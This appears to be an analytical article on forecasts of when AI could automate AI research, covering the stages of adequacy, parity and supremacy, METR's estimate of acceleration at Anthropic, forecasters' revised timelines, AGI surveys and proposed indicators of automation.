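AI that succeeds at 80% of research tasks could be past parity or not even adequate, depending on how it fails. If agents fail at random, and can tell when they have failed, three attempts at each task would raise the success rate to 99%. But if they always fail at the same fifth of the tasks, more attempts won't help, and a laboratory without people might stop completely. OpenAI's success rates vary so much between kinds of task that at least some of the failures probably recur on the same tasks.

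Researchers also chose to delegate these tasks, so performance on them provides little evidence of how well AI can choose what to study. METR (2026) raises a similar concern about benchmarks for AI research. Agents may find good solutions to textbook problems but be unable to improve algorithms that leading companies have already heavily optimised.

To get a probability, we have to assign weights, and the ones here are guesses chosen to show the method. Say there is a 50% chance that the success rate reaches 80% in September 2027, a 30% chance that it gets there in August 2028, and a 20% chance that it stalls. Once it reaches 80%, parity follows at once (20%), after one year (30%), after three years (30%) or later still (20%). If the length of this gap doesn't depend on when the success rate reaches 80%, the chance of parity is 31% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2030. Someone who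 gave 30% to no gap and 40% to a one-year gap would get 44% by the end of 2028 from the same data.

### Targets and forecasts for AI research

OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a target with no probability attached, and the company will judge for itself whether it has succeeded. OpenAI declared its previous target, a research intern, finished on schedule in September 2026, but FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gave only a 43% chance that the system meets a stricter definition that requires it to be "autonomous".

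In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. He argues that AI research is mostly engineering, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Agents already do much of this, so he thinks they could keep improving AI even if they never had a radical new idea, though more slowly.

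Some of his evidence is less favourable. On a test of improving small language models, the best agents in spring 2026 scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by the models' own developers. The two rejected conference papers also weaken his argument, because the agents failed there at judgement, not engineering.

The table lists his forecast with others about AI research. Cotra's dates count from 2026, when she wrote them.

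| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Adequacy: AI alone makes some progress | Within a couple of years |
| Cotra | Parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Another couple of years later |
| Cotra | Supremacy: progress would be faster without people | Within a further year |
| Redwood Research | Parity, compared with going back to the AI of 2020 | Median early 2031 |
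| Clark, 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | A company would rather lose all its software engineers than its coding AI | Median mid-2028 |
| FutureSearch, October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports crossing its own threshold for automating or accelerating AI research | 31% by the end of 2027 |

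### The revisions of November 2026

Several forecasters have moved their dates forward since October, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

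That figure surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had been using a model that gave it less than a 4% chance. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was around 2030.

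They have also redefined "superhuman AI researcher". They now say one exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Like parity, this compares AI alone with people alone, but the human side is much stronger than any real company's staff.

Lifland and colleagues try several methods. Extending the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much of its work AI leads gives late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's figure. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from the same few months at one company.

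METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

A simple extrapolation shows how much this matters. Lifland and colleagues also consider a figure of 1.2 for AI's contribution in May. If the extra speed grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 3.3 months. At that rate, research would reach 25 times its old pace in April 2028. The *AI 2027* group once gave its superhuman AI researcher that multiplier. METR's figure for all developers puts the extra speed in November at only about 0.3, which moves the date to 2031.

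Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster, and pointed out that METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

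In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says that without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His forecast seems easier to defend than one that treats 2027 as the expected year. METR's report is a good reason to predict earlier dates, but the evidence that AI has improved at choosing what to research is much weaker than the evidence that models are improving faster.

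The overall forecast also depends on the chance of a slowdown. If someone gives a 60% chance that a stage arrives by some date without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 42%. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, so one may well happen.

### All professional work

People often quote forecasts about all professional work as if they were about research. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a demanding definition. The forecasting site Metaculus asks about lists of tests, and the research group AI Impacts asked AI academics two differently worded questions.

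| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a list of tests, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
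| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

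The two AI Impacts questions are nearly equivalent, since an occupation is a set of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The gap suggests many respondents had no settled view, and is a reason not to give much weight to any exact year from a survey.

The definitions explain only some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The standard of top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, higher than the panel's, yet Lifland and colleagues give AI about an even chance of meeting it before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report, but one report is unlikely to move most members' forecasts by two decades. The two groups seem to disagree about how fast a lead in AI research would spread to other work.

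Forecasts diverge further when they include physical work. In Asterisk, Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and has a median forecast of fifty. Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their intelligence, which better AI could improve. Lee thinks they also lack good hands and can't work long without repairs, and that chip factories depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

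### Six years of progress in two

Even if we know when a stage will arrive, we still need to forecast how much faster progress will be then. Forecasters in a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave an 18% chance that, if AI comes to beat people on month-long projects, six years of AI progress would be compressed into two, a threefold speed-up.

The 18% is the probability of a threefold speed-up if such AI arrives in time. The overall probability also depends on how likely the AI is to arrive. For example, if it has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and a threefold speed-up is impossible without it, the overall probability is 9%. The 18% is a low estimate from people who have just imagined AI that good, but it fits the view that experiments and computing power would still limit the pace.

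Anthropic's safety policy uses a lower threshold, which Chan and colleagues describe as two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, compressed into one. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's line for "dramatic acceleration". But METR compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so its estimate doesn't translate directly into either measure. A threefold speed-up is also the highest that METR says would not surprise it.

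### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If 1.7 is right, his forecast was much too low. Cotra admitted a similar mistake earlier in the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Of the 19 METR tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. It solved only four reliably, and its time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so even a forecast that clearly underestimated progress is hard to score exactly.

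Lee, by contrast, expected delivery robots to spread sooner than they did. Around 2020 he watched small robots bring people lunch and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked, and the company behind them has grown a lot, but six years later they still weren't everywhere.

Forecasters have judged progress to be both behind and ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario, which would put it two to five months behind after sixteen months. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because the first judgement covers the scenario's predictions in general and the second covers only the speed-up, but the swing is large for three months.

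The group's other forecasts have moved as much. A programming error in the 2025 model had made its forecast for the superhuman coder about nine months too early. The AI Futures Project's replacement model, released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, before the recent reversal. If careful forecasters' medians can move by years within months, a range of a few years around today's medians is too narrow.

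### Better indicators

Forecasters would have to guess less if companies published more about how they work. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures. The table covers six that a company could mostly take from its own records or a short survey.

| Indicator | What automation should do to it | What else could cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing takes a larger share than pay | Dearer chips, bigger training runs or waste |
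| Researchers' time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Headcount and spread of performance | Fewer researchers, with a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding or the job market |
| Use of computing power | More goes to the company's own agents, relative to customers | Changes in customer demand |
| AI's part in major decisions | People adopt more of its recommendations unchanged | Staff may understate AI's role |
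| Permission lists | AI may take more actions without approval | Written rules may not match practice |

Capital's share of spending is the easiest measure to calculate and one of the easiest to misread. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices double and the company buys the same number, the share rises to 86% with no automation at all. Reporting the share alongside a breakdown of what the computing power is used for would help, because automation should raise spending on running agents, while bigger training runs should not.

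Headcount can point the wrong way for years, because research teams may grow before they shrink, as in Fourie's model.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. The measures may also miss the most important change, because they might barely move when the last bottleneck is automated, even if progress speeds up enormously.

Another proposal is to directly compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same research tasks. This would give more warning and narrow the gap that most weakens the forecast in the worked example, but it costs much more than adding up computing bills.

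### What should change the estimates

Each stage needs its own evidence, because a finding that brings one closer may leave the others where they were.

| Stage | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Large speed-up of AI research | Models from several developers improve at twice the old rate, without faster growth in computing | METR's estimate falls towards 1.1 as more models come out |
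| Adequacy | Agents left alone for a month on an ordinary project are still making progress in the last week | Agents with larger budgets still get stuck within days |
| Parity | Blind graders rate AI-only work on new, open-ended questions as highly as work by people without AI | Success on long tasks levels off, with the same kinds of task failing each time |
| Supremacy | AI alone beats people with AI, including at choosing experiments | People's corrections still improve results with each new model |
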